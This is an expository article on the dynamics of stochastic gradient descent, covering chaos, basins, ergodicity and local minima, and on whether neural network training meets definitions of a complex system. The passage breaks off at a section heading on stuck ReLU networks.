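# Is Neural Network Training a Complex System? Chaos, Local Minima and Ergodicity in Stochastic Gradient Descent

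## Training as motion through a space of networks

A neural network is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it turns an input (an image, a sentence) into an output (a label, the next word). To train the network, a program gives the weights random values, then thousands or millions of times compares the network's outputs with the correct ones and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A network for a classroom exercise has a few dozen weights, and a large language model has billions.

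Each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training traces a path through that space from a random network to a trained one. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa, 2024) follows such paths for a network of 83 weights. It treats the training algorithm as a dynamical system, meaning a state and a rule that gives the next state. We can then ask the kinds of questions physicists ask about the weather or glass, such as whether two nearly identical starting points stay close together, whether they lead to the same end, whether training can get stuck at a poor setting of the weights, and whether one long run visits every state it could visit.

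These questions can have different answers in the same system, even one whose loss has only one weight, so asking only whether training is "complex" or "chaotic" would conflate them.

### The update rule

Most training uses some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here the state θₜ is the list of all the weights after t steps. The loss L is a number that measures the network's error. The loss landscape is the graph of L as a function of all the weights, with height representing error. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights downhill. The learning rate η sets how far they move for a gradient of a given size.

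Bₜ is the batch, a small random set of training examples that the program uses to estimate the gradient at step t. The estimate equals the gradient over the full data set plus an error that averages to zero over the possible draws. This error is the noise that makes the method stochastic. If every batch contains all the data, the noise disappears and the method becomes full-batch gradient descent, a deterministic map that always sends the same point to the same next point. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) also describes full-batch training as a deterministic map, and it classifies small-batch training as a random dynamical system.

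In practice, the distinction between deterministic and noisy training is a little blurred. Computers draw batches from a pseudo-random sequence fixed by a single number, the seed, so a noisy run repeats exactly if it uses the same seed and the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order. But each step applies a different map, because the batch changes and the learning rate usually follows a schedule. Anyone who compares two runs has to state whether they used the same batches. The state can also include more than the weights. Popular variants of SGD such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, so two runs with equal weights but different averages will have different weights after the next step.

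### A loss with two wells

Take a single weight x and the loss L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4. Its graph has the shape of a W with rounded corners: the loss is zero at x = +1 and x = −1, with a hill of height 1/4 between them at x = 0. The slope is x³ − x, so a step of noiseless gradient descent is

x → x − η(x³ − x) = (1 + η)x − ηx³

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) works out the behaviour of this map in detail. The map describes a small neural network as well as a ball in a bowl. The network has two weights, x and y, and outputs their product, with target 1 and loss (xy − 1)²/2. If the weights start out equal, they stay equal, and their common value follows exactly the map above. *From Stability to Chaos* (Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) arrives at the same map in other coordinates, from two-layer networks with quadratic activations and orthogonal training data. A hill in the loss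 that completely blocks the path of a single weight may have a way round it when the network has more weights.

The points +1 and −1 are local minima, meaning that no small change of x lowers the loss. In general, a point elsewhere may have lower loss than a local minimum, but these two have zero loss, the lowest possible. The point 0 is a maximum, and a run that starts exactly there never moves because the slope is zero. In the two-weight network, the corresponding point x = y = 0 is a saddle point. The gradient is zero there too, but the loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. A run that passes close to a saddle point slows down because the gradient nearby is small, but nearly every run eventually leaves.

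Whether a minimum attracts depends on its curvature. Close to a minimum with curvature λ, the loss looks like a parabola, and each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means λ < 2/η. With many weights, the same calculation applies to each principal direction of the landscape, so the largest curvature must be below 2/η. This curvature is called the sharpness, and it is the top eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). In the double well, the curvature at ±1 is 2, so these minima attract if η < 1. The threshold 2/η is exact for a quadratic, and in full-batch training of real networks the sharpness often hovers around it, a regime called the edge of stability.

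### Where a run ends, and two meanings of "basin"

With η = 0.5, a run that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.47, and after nine steps it is within 0.00001 of +1. So far this matches the picture of a ball rolling down the nearer side of the hill.

A run that starts at 1.70 overshoots the minimum on its first step, lands at 0.0935, just to the right of the hilltop, and then moves to +1. A run that starts at 1.75 lands at −0.0547, just to the left of the hilltop, and ends at −1. The boundary between these outcomes is √3, about 1.732, from which a single step lands exactly on the hilltop. There are more boundaries farther out. From 2.148, the first step lands on −√3 and the second on the hilltop, while starts at 2.221 and 2.234 take three and four steps to reach it. The boundaries approach √5, about 2.236, and each is about six times closer to it than the one before. Between successive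 boundaries the outcomes alternate, with runs ending at −1, then +1, then −1. From any start beyond √5, the run swings from side to side in ever larger steps and diverges. Hofmann gives the general formulas, in which the first boundary is at √(1 + 1/η) and divergence begins at √(1 + 2/η).

None of this would happen with infinitely small steps, because the sign of the starting point would then determine the outcome. The sensitivity is also mild, since halving the error in the starting point almost halves the share of starts whose outcome is uncertain. Some basin boundaries are much more sensitive. In the extreme case, a riddled basin, every point has points with other outcomes arbitrarily close to it.

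The example shows the difference between two meanings of "basin" in the literature. The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which a given training procedure ends there. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, define it this way for any point where the gradient vanishes, including saddles. This basin depends on the procedure as well as the landscape, so changing η moves its boundaries. A linearly connected basin, which many papers simply call a loss basin, depends only on the landscape. It is a region in which the loss never rises noticeably along the straight line between two trained networks. The loss barrier between two networks is the largest rise in loss along that line above the interpolated loss of its ends. In the example, the barrier between +1 and −1 is 1/4, the height of the hill.

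The loss falls all the way from 1.75 to +1, so 1.75 belongs with +1 if we group points by the shape of the landscape. But training that starts at 1.75 ends at −1, so grouping points by where training ends puts 1.75 with −1.

The second meaning can also mislead, because a high barrier on the straight line between two networks is weak evidence that they lie in separate valleys. The two-weight network is overparameterized, meaning that it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Its two weights have to match only one number, so the zero-loss settings form a curve, xy = 1. One can move along this curve from (10, 0.1) to (0.1, 10) without any loss, but the straight line between those points passes through (5.05, 5.05), where the loss is about 300. On the straight line between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), the barrier is only 0.008, and the experimenter has to choose whether that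 counts as "noticeable".

Extra weights also make outcomes near the boundary of divergence harder to predict. Liang and Montúfar study the same two-weight loss, with a general target, at learning rates where some of the minima are still stable. On the line x = y, with target 1, their formula for the boundary reduces to √(1 + 2/η), the value above. Every neighbourhood of a boundary point, however small, contains starting points that converge to zero-loss settings of every size from the smallest possible upwards, and others that converge to the saddle. Random starting points in such a neighbourhood reach minima whose sharpness covers the whole range below 2/η. Almost every starting point inside the boundary converges to a minimum, but there is no practical way to predict which one.

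### Past the stability limit

At η = 0.95, runs still end at +1 or −1, but the loss can rise along the way. For example, one step from 1.25 leads to 0.58 and raises the loss from 0.079 to 0.109 before the run converges. Chen and colleagues call this the catapult phase and prove that it begins at η = 2√2 − 2, about 0.83. At or below that value, the loss never rises on any run that converges.

Above η = 1 neither minimum attracts, but training need not diverge, because the cubic term limits the overshoot. At η = 1.1 a run that starts near +1 ends up alternating between 0.815 and 1.116. The curvature is 0.99 at the first point, below the limit 2/η = 1.82, and 2.74 at the second, above the limit. The cycle attracts because the contraction at the first point outweighs the expansion at the second. Hofmann shows that this two-step cycle attracts up to η = √5 − 1, about 1.236. There a cycle of four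 steps takes over, followed by cycles of eight, sixteen and so on, at increasingly close values of η that converge to about 1.3023.

Beyond that value, the iterates never settle into a repeating pattern at many learning rates, and their motion is chaotic. Chaos is bounded deterministic motion in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast on average. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of separation, positive if the trajectories separate and negative if they converge. For a map g of one variable, it is the long-run average of ln|g′(x)| over the iterates, because one step stretches a small gap at x by a factor of |g′(x)|. Here g′(x) = 1 + η − 3ηx². For a run that has settled at a minimum, the exponent is ln|1 − 2η|. At η = 0.75 this is −0.69, so the gap halves at every step.

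Between the chaotic learning rates there are windows in which runs settle into a stable cycle. Whether training in such a window counts as chaotic can depend on the definition of chaos, and Liang and Montúfar remark that there is no universal one. Chen and colleagues use Li and Yorke's definition, which requires cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose runs repeatedly approach one another and separate. That set can have zero length, so their theorem allows learning rates at which the map is chaotic in this sense but almost every run joins a stable cycle. Runs started from random weights would then show nothing irregular. Liang and Montúfar measure chaos by topological entropy, roughly the growth rate of the number of distinguishable trajectories, and find that it is at least ln 3 in a system where almost every run either converges or diverges. Both theorems concern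 the full set of possible trajectories. The Lyapunov exponent of a typical run is closer to what an experiment on a network can measure, so it is the better criterion for whether training is chaotic.

When the learning rate η is just above 1.3023, a run still stays inside one well. At η = 1.5, for example, a step from the right-hand well can reach at most 1.24, and a step changes sign only if it starts beyond 1.29. A run that starts near +1 therefore stays between 0.23 and 1.24, and a run that starts near −1 stays between −1.24 and −0.23. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (Kong and Tao, 2020) describes the same stage for a loss with a broad shape and many tiny wells. As the learning rate grows, the motion inside a single tiny well goes through period doubling and becomes irregular. The paper calls this local chaos, and uses the term global chaos once the steps are large enough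 to leave the well.

In the double well, a run can cross the hill once the highest value it can reach equals the value at which a step changes the parameter's sign. The ratio of the two is 2(1 + η)/(3√3), which reaches 1 at η = 3√3/2 − 1, about 1.598. Just above this threshold, crossings are rare, and a chaotic run stays on one side for long stretches.

Up to 1.598, a run can be chaotic yet confined to one well. This is also the simplest example of ergodicity breaking. A process is ergodic if a quantity's average over one long run equals its average over the whole long-run distribution, wherever the run started. Here, the average of x is positive for every run in the right-hand well and negative for every run in the left-hand one, however long the run lasts. The average always depends on the starting point because each run never reaches half of the states open to the system.

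### The solvable case at η = 2

At η = 2 the map is x → 3x − 2x³. If x = √2 cos φ, the identity cos 3φ = 4 cos³φ − 3 cos φ gives −√2 cos 3φ as the next value, so each step triples the angle, apart from a change of sign. (In the rescaled variable x/√2, the map is minus the Chebyshev polynomial of degree three.) Each step therefore also triples any small difference in angle, and the Lyapunov exponent is ln 3, about 1.10.

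A difference of one millionth should then reach size one after about 13 steps, since 3¹³ is about 1.6 million. Iterating the map confirms this. Two runs from 0.500000 and 0.500001 are 0.56 apart after 12 steps. After 13 steps, one is at −0.97 and the other at +0.61. Knowing the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about six steps.

Although a single run is highly unpredictable, its long-run statistics can be computed exactly. For almost every start, the share of time that a run spends near x follows the density 1/(π√(2 − x²)) on the interval from −√2 to √2, which is lowest in the middle and highest at the ends. The run therefore spends half its steps farther from 0 than the two minima are, and its average loss is 1/8, half the height of the hill. Neither figure depends on where the run began, apart from exceptions such as exactly 0 or exactly 1, which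 have total length zero. For η above 2, almost every run diverges.

Kong and Tao say that chaos and ergodicity commonly occur together, but don't assume that chaos always brings ergodicity. They construct one-dimensional losses on which every run stays bounded at an arbitrarily large learning rate, yet the only possible long-run distribution is concentrated at a fixed point. They also warn that a loss with several broad wells can have several long-run distributions, and that the starting point determines which one a run reaches. They distinguish ergodicity from mixing, a stronger property that requires a set of different starting points to spread out into the same final distribution. They have numerical evidence of mixing for gradient descent but no proof.

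### Measuring separation in a real network

With 83 weights, let alone billions, there is no formula to average and no infinite run to average over. Danovski and colleagues estimate the exponent directly. They add a small random number to every weight of a starting network, train the original and a set of perturbed copies with full-batch gradient descent, and add up the absolute differences between their weights at each step. The estimate is

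Λ = (1/τ) ln(average distance at step τ / average distance at step 0)

where τ is the time at which the distance stops growing because it has reached the size of the region in which the motion takes place. The result is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, and it varies from one starting network to another.

The measured exponent depends heavily on how long the runs are followed. In the double well at η = 0.5, where there is no chaos, two runs started at 0.001000 and 0.001001 must first move off the hilltop. There each step multiplies the gap between them by 1.5, and over sixteen steps the gap grows more than four-hundredfold. Then both runs arrive at +1 and the gap vanishes. An experimenter who stopped after ten steps would report a positive exponent of about 0.4. Two runs can therefore separate exponentially for part of training and still agree completely at the end. A claim of chaos requires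 evidence that the separation persists while the motion remains bounded.

### What noise changes

A run at η = 0.5 that has reached +1 stays there without noise, but steady noise will eventually carry it over the hill. Farid uses the same double well to illustrate the physicist Hendrik Kramers's classical result that the mean waiting time for a crossing grows as e^(ΔL/D), where ΔL is the height of the barrier and D is the intensity of the noise. The fitted barrier in Farid's simulations is 0.23, close to the true 0.25. With the curvatures of the double well included, the formula gives a mean wait of about 4.4 × e^(1/(4D)), in units of 1/η steps. This is about 660 units at D = 0.05 and 1.2 million at D = 0.02.

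Both processes are ergodic over unlimited time. But a training run of 10,000 units would cross many times in the first and almost certainly never in the second, so in the second the starting point matters as much as it would if the process were not ergodic. A theorem about the limit of infinite time therefore doesn't show whether a run of realistic length gets close to that limit.

This formula also assumes steady noise, which SGD does not always have. Kong and Tao note that at a fixed learning rate, SGD generally converges to a distribution whose spread depends on the learning rate, rather than to a point. An overparameterized network can be an exception. If it fits every training example exactly, and each example's loss is at its minimum there, the gradient is zero on every batch. The noise then vanishes, so it cannot move the run away from that point. Hofmann avoids this by adding random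 errors to the target, so that noise persists at the minimum.

Training can also get stuck without reaching a minimum. Suppose the first weight of the two-weight network passes through a ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Once that weight is zero or negative, the unit is "dead": the output and both gradients are zero, and the loss stays at 1/2 for the rest of the run. Hofmann shows that for equal weights starting in the right-hand well, this can happen only above η = 1.598, exactly the learning rate at which the two wells of the smooth map join. Above that rate, a run can leave its starting well by crossing zero in the smooth network, but the same crossing permanently stops learning in the ReLU network.

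### Four separate properties

Side by side, the noiseless cases look like this.

| Learning rate | Do nearby runs keep separating? | Can a settled run change wells? | Do long-run averages forget the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | No | No |
| 1.1 | No | No | No |
| 1.3023 to 1.598 | At many values | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for almost every start |

Sensitivity at the boundary has no column of its own because it overlaps with the others. It already occurs at η = 0.5, where both minima are stable, and the only sign of it there is that neighbouring starting points end in different places.

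Chaos, trapping, ergodicity and boundary sensitivity therefore each need separate evidence. A positive Lyapunov exponent does not show that a run can reach the rest of the landscape, since a chaotic run between 1.3023 and 1.598 never does. A change of outcome after a small perturbation does not prove chaos, as the starts at 1.70 and 1.75 show. Both of those runs end with zero loss, so comparing losses cannot replace comparing weights.

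## Does training meet a definition of a complex system?

Scientists call ant colonies, economies, brains and the climate complex systems, but do not agree on what the term means. *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2019) gives one definition specific enough to check against training. Under this definition, a system is complex if it meets five conditions and has at least one of eight products that emerge from them. The conditions are many elements, many interactions between them, disorder, feedback, and non-equilibrium, which means that the system is open to its environment and often driven from outside. The products are nonlinearity, self-organisation, nested structure, robustness of order, robustness of function, modularity, memory and adaptive behaviour. Only systems with a function, such as living ones, can have the last four.

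### The case that training qualifies

The mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn has argued that a network under gradient-based training meets this definition. His argument starts from single neurons rather than from the loss landscape. A neuron adds up the signals it receives, transforms the sum and passes the result on, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between two neurons. In the forward pass, signals travel from input to output and produce the network's answer. In the backward pass, error signals travel the other way through the same connections. This procedure, backpropagation, computes the gradient. For a single training example, the weight on the connection from neuron i to neuron j changes by the rule

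w → w − η aᵢ δⱼ

where aᵢ is the signal that neuron i sent forward and δⱼ is the error signal at neuron j.

Numerosity is easy to establish. Becker-Kahn counts neurons as the elements and weights as the interactions. He compares the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a large model with the roughly 100,000 bees in a hive. The largest models he considers have about a trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights.

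He reads disorder as decentralised control. The update rule for a weight uses only the signals at the two ends of its connection, so no neuron's update depends on how the others are about to change. The same rule provides the feedback, because aᵢ and δⱼ change w, and w then scales the next signals that pass between the two neurons. He argues for non-equilibrium by analogy with heat and energy. Energy flows into a physical system that is out of equilibrium. Similarly, data enter the network at the input neurons during training, and errors enter at the output neurons.

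He names robustness, self-organisation and nonlinearity as products. A trained network usually still works after losing a few neurons or weights. The loss settles at a plateau, and different runs often produce similar internal structures. The equations for how the weights move are nonlinear.

### Is backpropagation decentralised?

The step from local updates to decentralised control is the most doubtful one. The two-weight network shows why. With an input of 1 it computes xy, and its error is e = xy − 1. The rule above becomes

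x → x − η · 1 · (ye)  and  y → y − η · x · e

Each update is a local calculation that needs two signals and no overall plan, but those signals carry information about most of the network. With two weights, e depends on both, and the error signal for x contains y. In a deep network, the error signal for an early weight likewise depends on the later weights along every path to the output.

Wiesner and Ladyman contrast the traffic lanes of an ant colony, which no central mechanism controls, with supermarket checkout lines, which a central management controls. Becker-Kahn compares training with a beehive, which cools when it overheats because each bee reacts separately to the heat. Training differs from the hive in that backpropagation computes, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone changed. A bee feels the temperature but has no information about how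 much its own behaviour will change the temperature of the whole hive.

Other parts of training are also centralised. A person chooses the loss, and a program updates all the weights at the same time. Developers of large language models commonly use gradient clipping, which shrinks every update by the same factor when the length of the whole gradient exceeds a set threshold, so the update of one weight depends on the updates of all the others. Control in training is therefore decentralised only in the weak sense that nobody assigns values to individual weights.

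### Two readings of disorder

It is also unclear whether "disorder" should mean decentralised control. *Measuring complexity* uses it to mean randomness, or a lack of correlation between parts, and measures it by variance or by Shannon entropy (the uncertainty in a probability distribution). The paper mentions central control only when discussing self-organisation. However, a 2020 book by the same authors pairs disorder with diversity. Henschen (2021), in *Essay Review*, and a short review from the University of York both summarise this feature as interactions that are not centrally coordinated or controlled, between components that may differ. So Becker-Kahn's reading, which he concedes may look esoteric, follows the book.

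The two readings can give different answers. Suppose all the weights in each layer of a fully connected network start at the same value. The neurons within a hidden layer then receive identical signals and updates, so they stay identical for the whole run. The updates are still local, but these neurons have no disorder in the sense of missing correlation. Random initial weights break the symmetry, which is one reason practitioners use them, and random batches add disorder over time. An ordinary training run therefore satisfies the condition as the article states it, whether or not training counts as centrally controlled.

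The article requires disorder in every complex system, but Kinney, in *What Is a Complex System?*, a review of the book with the same title, finds that the book treats disorder and diversity as neither necessary nor sufficient. According to *What is a Complex System, After All?*, Ladyman, Wiesner and a co-author had earlier rejected nonlinearity, feedback and lack of central control on the same grounds. In the preprint of that earlier work, *What is a complex system?* (Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner, 2011), they list their own necessary conditions, which they say may not be jointly sufficient. People may therefore disagree about whether training is a complex system because they use different versions of the definition.

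### An open system that can stop

Training clearly has feedback. Wiesner and Ladyman illustrate feedback with equations for foxes and rabbits, in which each population's growth depends on the size of the other. Similarly, the update to each of x and y depends on the value of the other.

Training less clearly meets the requirement of non-equilibrium. Once an overparameterized network fits every example exactly, the error signals can be zero. Data then still flow through the network but no longer change the weights. Training is out of equilibrium only while there are errors left to correct or noise keeps the weights moving.

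Wiesner and Ladyman measure distance from equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log [P(s)/Q(s)]

where the sum runs over the states s, P is the current probability distribution over them and Q is the equilibrium distribution. The divergence is zero only if P equals Q. To apply it to training, one needs to know the distribution of weights that runs approach in the long run. If there are several such distributions and the starting point selects one, the measure has no definite value until someone chooses a Q. So one has to answer the question about ergodicity before one can measure how far training satisfies this condition.

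### Which products does training have?

The definition requires just one product, so Becker-Kahn needs only one of his three examples to hold.

Wiesner and Ladyman warn against confusing nonlinearity in a complex system with nonlinearity in a dynamical system, and Henschen reports that the book treats nonlinear equations as neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity. The book requires that the parts together do something different from the sum of what each does alone. Training has this property. At x = y = 0, the two-weight network has loss 1/2. Raising either weight alone to 1 leaves the loss unchanged, but raising both to 1 reduces it to zero.

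The evidence for robustness concerns the finished network rather than training. Wiesner and Ladyman distinguish the order in a system, such as the division of labour in a hive, from the order it produces, such as the honeycomb. If training is the system, the trained network is its product, and one that survives the loss of a few neurons is like a sturdy honeycomb. Training itself would be robust if a disturbed run still reached the outcome it would have reached undisturbed. In the double well, the starts at 1.70 and 1.75 show that this can fail even without chaos.

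The dispute about central control also applies to self-organisation. Measuring the order in a trained network cannot resolve it because, as Wiesner and Ladyman point out, order that a controller imposes can look the same as order that arises spontaneously. Henschen finds a similar difficulty in ferromagnets, whose order depends on a temperature that the experimenter controls. The learning rate η has a comparable role in training. The edge of stability is a better candidate for self-organisation, because the sharpness hovers near 2/η although nobody sets it there.

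On balance, a large network that starts from random weights meets the definition in *Measuring complexity*, at least while it is still learning. It has enough elements, its random starting weights and random batches create disorder, and the interaction between its weights makes it nonlinear.

### How little follows from the label

Training a linear regression, a much simpler model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, also meets the definition. Suppose the model has a million inputs, random initial weights, random batches, and enough varied data that only one setting of the weights minimises the loss. Its many weights interact, because each weight's update depends on an error to which all the weights contribute. The training also has disorder, feedback and an inflow of data. The joint effect of the weights differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, with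 two inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²/2. When both weights are zero, the loss is 1/2. Raising either weight to 1 reduces the loss to zero, but raising both leaves it at 1/2.

Yet the loss landscape of this regression is a single bowl. In full-batch training below the stability limit, the gap between any two runs shrinks. Training is not chaotic, has no poor minimum to get stuck in, and has long-run averages that do not depend on the starting point. The same holds with random batches if the learning rate is small enough. Conversely, the double well at η = 2 is chaotic, and its long-run averages are the same for almost every starting point, but it has only one weight, which is far too few elements for a complex system.

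One could exclude the regression by requiring richer emergent order, but the definition sets no threshold for it. Kinney has a related worry that the book's examples, which include matter and the whole universe, suggest that everything is either a complex system or part of one. He thinks the worry is answerable, since a beehive may be a complex system while a cutlery drawer is not, even if both belong to a larger complex system. But he also suggests that complexity may be a cluster concept, with clear examples and no exact boundary. *Complex systems are hard to control* defines a complex system more loosely, as one with many interacting components that adapt to their environment and evolve together, and the weights of the regression fit that description too.

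Wiesner and Ladyman write that "chaos and complexity are two distinct phenomena" and mention that a chaotic pendulum need not have any of the features of a complex system. They do not claim that their definition settles questions about chaos.

### Complexity as many stable states

In the physics of disordered materials, complexity has a narrower meaning. Giorgio Parisi shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for work in this field, and his *Nobel Lecture* (2023) describes a complex system as one that can stay in many different equilibrium states, while a simple system has one or a few.

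Many states often arise from frustration, which means that the interactions in a system can't all be satisfied at once. Suppose there are two tables, Ann wants to sit with Ben, and Ben wants to sit with Carl, but Ann and Carl refuse to sit together. Every seating plan breaks at least one of these wishes, and three different plans break exactly one. With thousands of people and random likes and dislikes, there can be an enormous number of good compromises. A simple ferromagnet can have just as many elements and interactions, but its interactions all tend to align neighbouring atoms. At low temperature and without an external field, it therefore has only two states, with most of the atoms pointing one way or the other. In the standard fully connected model of a spin glass, a magnetic alloy with randomly conflicting interactions, Parisi found infinitely many equilibrium states in the limit of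 infinite size.

This meaning is closer to the question of whether a run gets trapped, but knowing the number of states is not enough to tell. Parisi describes two arrangements. In one, the states are scattered at a fixed distance from one another, separated by barriers that, in the simplest theory, are exponentially large in the size of the system. In the other, each state has others arbitrarily close to it, with much lower barriers and nearly flat directions along which the system can move. A noisy run could therefore be stuck in the first arrangement but move freely between nearby states in the second.

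Counting the states of a neural network is also harder than counting its minima. The zero-loss settings of the two-weight network form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between them crosses a point where one weight is zero and the loss is 1/2. The curves are separate states, but every point on both gives the same function. Likewise, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections doesn't change any output, and ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A count of the different solutions training can find has to treat such copies as one.

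Frustration also depends on the data. Two training examples conflict if changing the weights to reduce the error on one increases the error on the other. An overparameterized network may resolve all these conflicts and fit every example. Parisi notes that in some models of learning, the many-state structure appears near the transition from perfect to partial learning. Whether a network is complex in this sense might therefore depend on the amount of data.

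### What experiments can measure

Wiesner and Ladyman say that any measure captures only one aspect of complexity, and they offer no direct measure of feedback. Chaos, trapping and ergodicity are easier to test, because each implies something about runs that an experimenter can check. Experimenters can test for chaos by measuring the gap between two nearly identical runs, and for ergodicity by comparing long-run averages from different starts. To test for trapping, they can check whether runs from different starts end at different losses, and whether more training or more noise lets the worse ones escape. On the regression with a million weights, these tests would be negative for chaos and trapping and positive for ergodicity.

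Henschen reports that the book leaves chaos out of its list of features partly because chaos is a property of deterministic systems, while many complex systems are random. Randomness is less of an obstacle to testing for chaos in SGD than in an economy or an ant colony, because an experimenter can train two slightly different networks on the same random batches.

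## Theorems and direct tests on bad local minima

A training run can get trapped in three ways. It can stop at a high training loss because no small change to the weights lowers the loss. It can stall on a plateau, where the loss falls so slowly that the run looks finished. Or it can reach zero training loss with a network that performs badly on new data, a failure the training loss doesn't show.

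Early researchers worried mostly that training would end at a high loss. In the late 1980s and early 1990s they worked with small networks, which were unreliable to train. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that this unreliability helped turn the field towards methods with convex losses, which have no poor local minima. Another reason to worry was a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest, cited by Kawaguchi (2016) in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient algorithm succeeds on every data set. But the proof concerns the worst possible data. Researchers who trained larger networks with SGD noticed that repeated runs performed very similarly, and later theory tried to explain why.

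### Why high-loss minima should be rare in high dimensions

A critical point, where the gradient is zero, cannot be a minimum if the loss curves downwards in even one direction. In a network with N weights, if each of the N curvatures were independently positive or negative with equal probability, a critical point would be a minimum with probability 2⁻ᴺ. That is about one in a thousand for ten weights and less than one in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

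The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and they are not independent. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues, 2017) derives the eigenvalue distribution for a large symmetric matrix with random Gaussian entries. It is a semicircle centred on zero, with density √(4 − λ²)/(2π) between −2 and 2. The eigenvalues also repel one another, so the probability that all of them are positive falls exponentially in N², faster than in the coin-flip estimate.

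*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) combined this picture with the physicists Bray and Dean's finding that, in a random Gaussian landscape, the position of the semicircle at a critical point depends on the loss there. At high loss the semicircle lies far to the left, and many directions lead down. When its centre is at +1, about 20% of directions still lead down, or 200,000 for a network with a million weights. Minima become typical only when the centre reaches +2, at a loss close to the global minimum.

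Gradient descent still leaves a high-loss saddle slowly, because many of the curvatures around it are close to zero. Along a direction with curvature −0.001, a run with learning rate 0.1 increases its distance from the saddle by 0.01% per step, and needs about 69,000 steps to increase it a thousandfold. Someone watching the loss could easily mistake the resulting plateau for a local minimum.

Real losses are not random Gaussian functions, so Dauphin and colleagues searched for critical points in the losses of small networks trained on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). The share of downward directions at these points rose with the loss, as predicted, although the eigenvalues did not follow an exact semicircle. Researchers later disputed whether the search had found critical points.

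### The spin-glass analogy

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive a random landscape from the network itself. They write the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. An active path contributes its input multiplied by every weight along it, and an inactive path contributes nothing. They then assume that every path has its own independent random input and that all paths are active with the same probability, whatever the inputs. They also assume that most weights are redundant, that the remaining distinct weights are spread evenly over the network, and that the sum of their squares is fixed. With H layers of weights, the loss then becomes, up to constants,

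L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) wᵢ₁ ⋯ wᵢ_H

where the X are independent Gaussian numbers and Λ grows with the size of the network. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a relative of the models Parisi studied, and mathematicians had already counted its critical points.

For large Λ, nearly all critical points with only a few downward directions lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum. With three layers, the band runs from −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ, on a scale where random weights have a loss near zero, so a run that stops in the band has achieved at least 98.5% of the possible reduction. Runs in this model do get trapped there, because reaching the global minimum means crossing barriers that grow in proportion to Λ, which takes a time exponential in Λ.

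Choromanska and colleagues compared this prediction with 1,000 networks trained on scaled-down MNIST images, each with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons. Small networks sometimes ended at poor losses, while the losses of larger ones clustered more tightly, even after rescaling. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell from 0.76 with 25 neurons to 0.41 with 500, so finding the lowest training loss would have brought less benefit in larger networks.

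The experiment supports the conclusion better than the derivation does. The derivation's assumptions fail in a real network, where many paths share each input and the input determines which paths are active. Kawaguchi points out that the simplified loss does not depend on the correct outputs, so it is the same whatever the network has to learn. It therefore cannot explain why some tasks are harder to train than others. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the calculation beyond ReLU but still described the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer derives explicit links between neural networks and spin glasses, and instead uses spin-glass-like functions to test gradient descent.

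### Deep linear networks

Kawaguchi's own theorem concerns deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation functions, and it does not assume a random landscape. The network's output is a product of matrices applied to the input, W_{H+1} ⋯ W₂W₁x, where H now counts the hidden layers. Such a network can only compute linear functions, but its loss is not convex in the weights. The two-weight network with output xy is the smallest example. For squared loss and under mild conditions on the data, Kawaguchi proves that every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle, for any depth and layer widths.

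The proof uses the rank of a matrix product, which is the number of independent directions it can transmit. At a local minimum, the gradient is zero and the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. If the product of the layers above the first has the highest rank its narrowest layer allows, these conditions imply that the network computes the best linear function it can represent. If the rank is lower, one can change the weights by arbitrarily small amounts, without changing the loss, so that the full product W_{H+1} ⋯ W₁ has as high a rank as the widths and the number of outputs allow. A close enough point with the same loss is still a local minimum, and Kawaguchi shows that a local minimum of that rank must be global.

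The theorem does not rule out plateaus. With more than one hidden layer, there are saddles with no downward curvature. One example is a network with three weights, output xyz, target 1 and loss (xyz − 1)²/2. At the origin all second derivatives are zero, and nearby the loss is lower by only about xyz, the product of three small numbers. If all weights start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent takes about 1,000 steps to bring them to 0.5. In the two-weight network it takes just over 40.

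Kawaguchi extends the result to ReLU networks by assuming that paths switch on and off at random, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over the switches then leaves a linear network. The extension drops five of the seven assumptions behind the spin-glass result, but the two it keeps remove the nonlinearity that distinguishes a practical network from a linear one. The theorem does imply that any bad local minimum in a practical network comes from its activation functions.

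### ReLU networks that do get stuck

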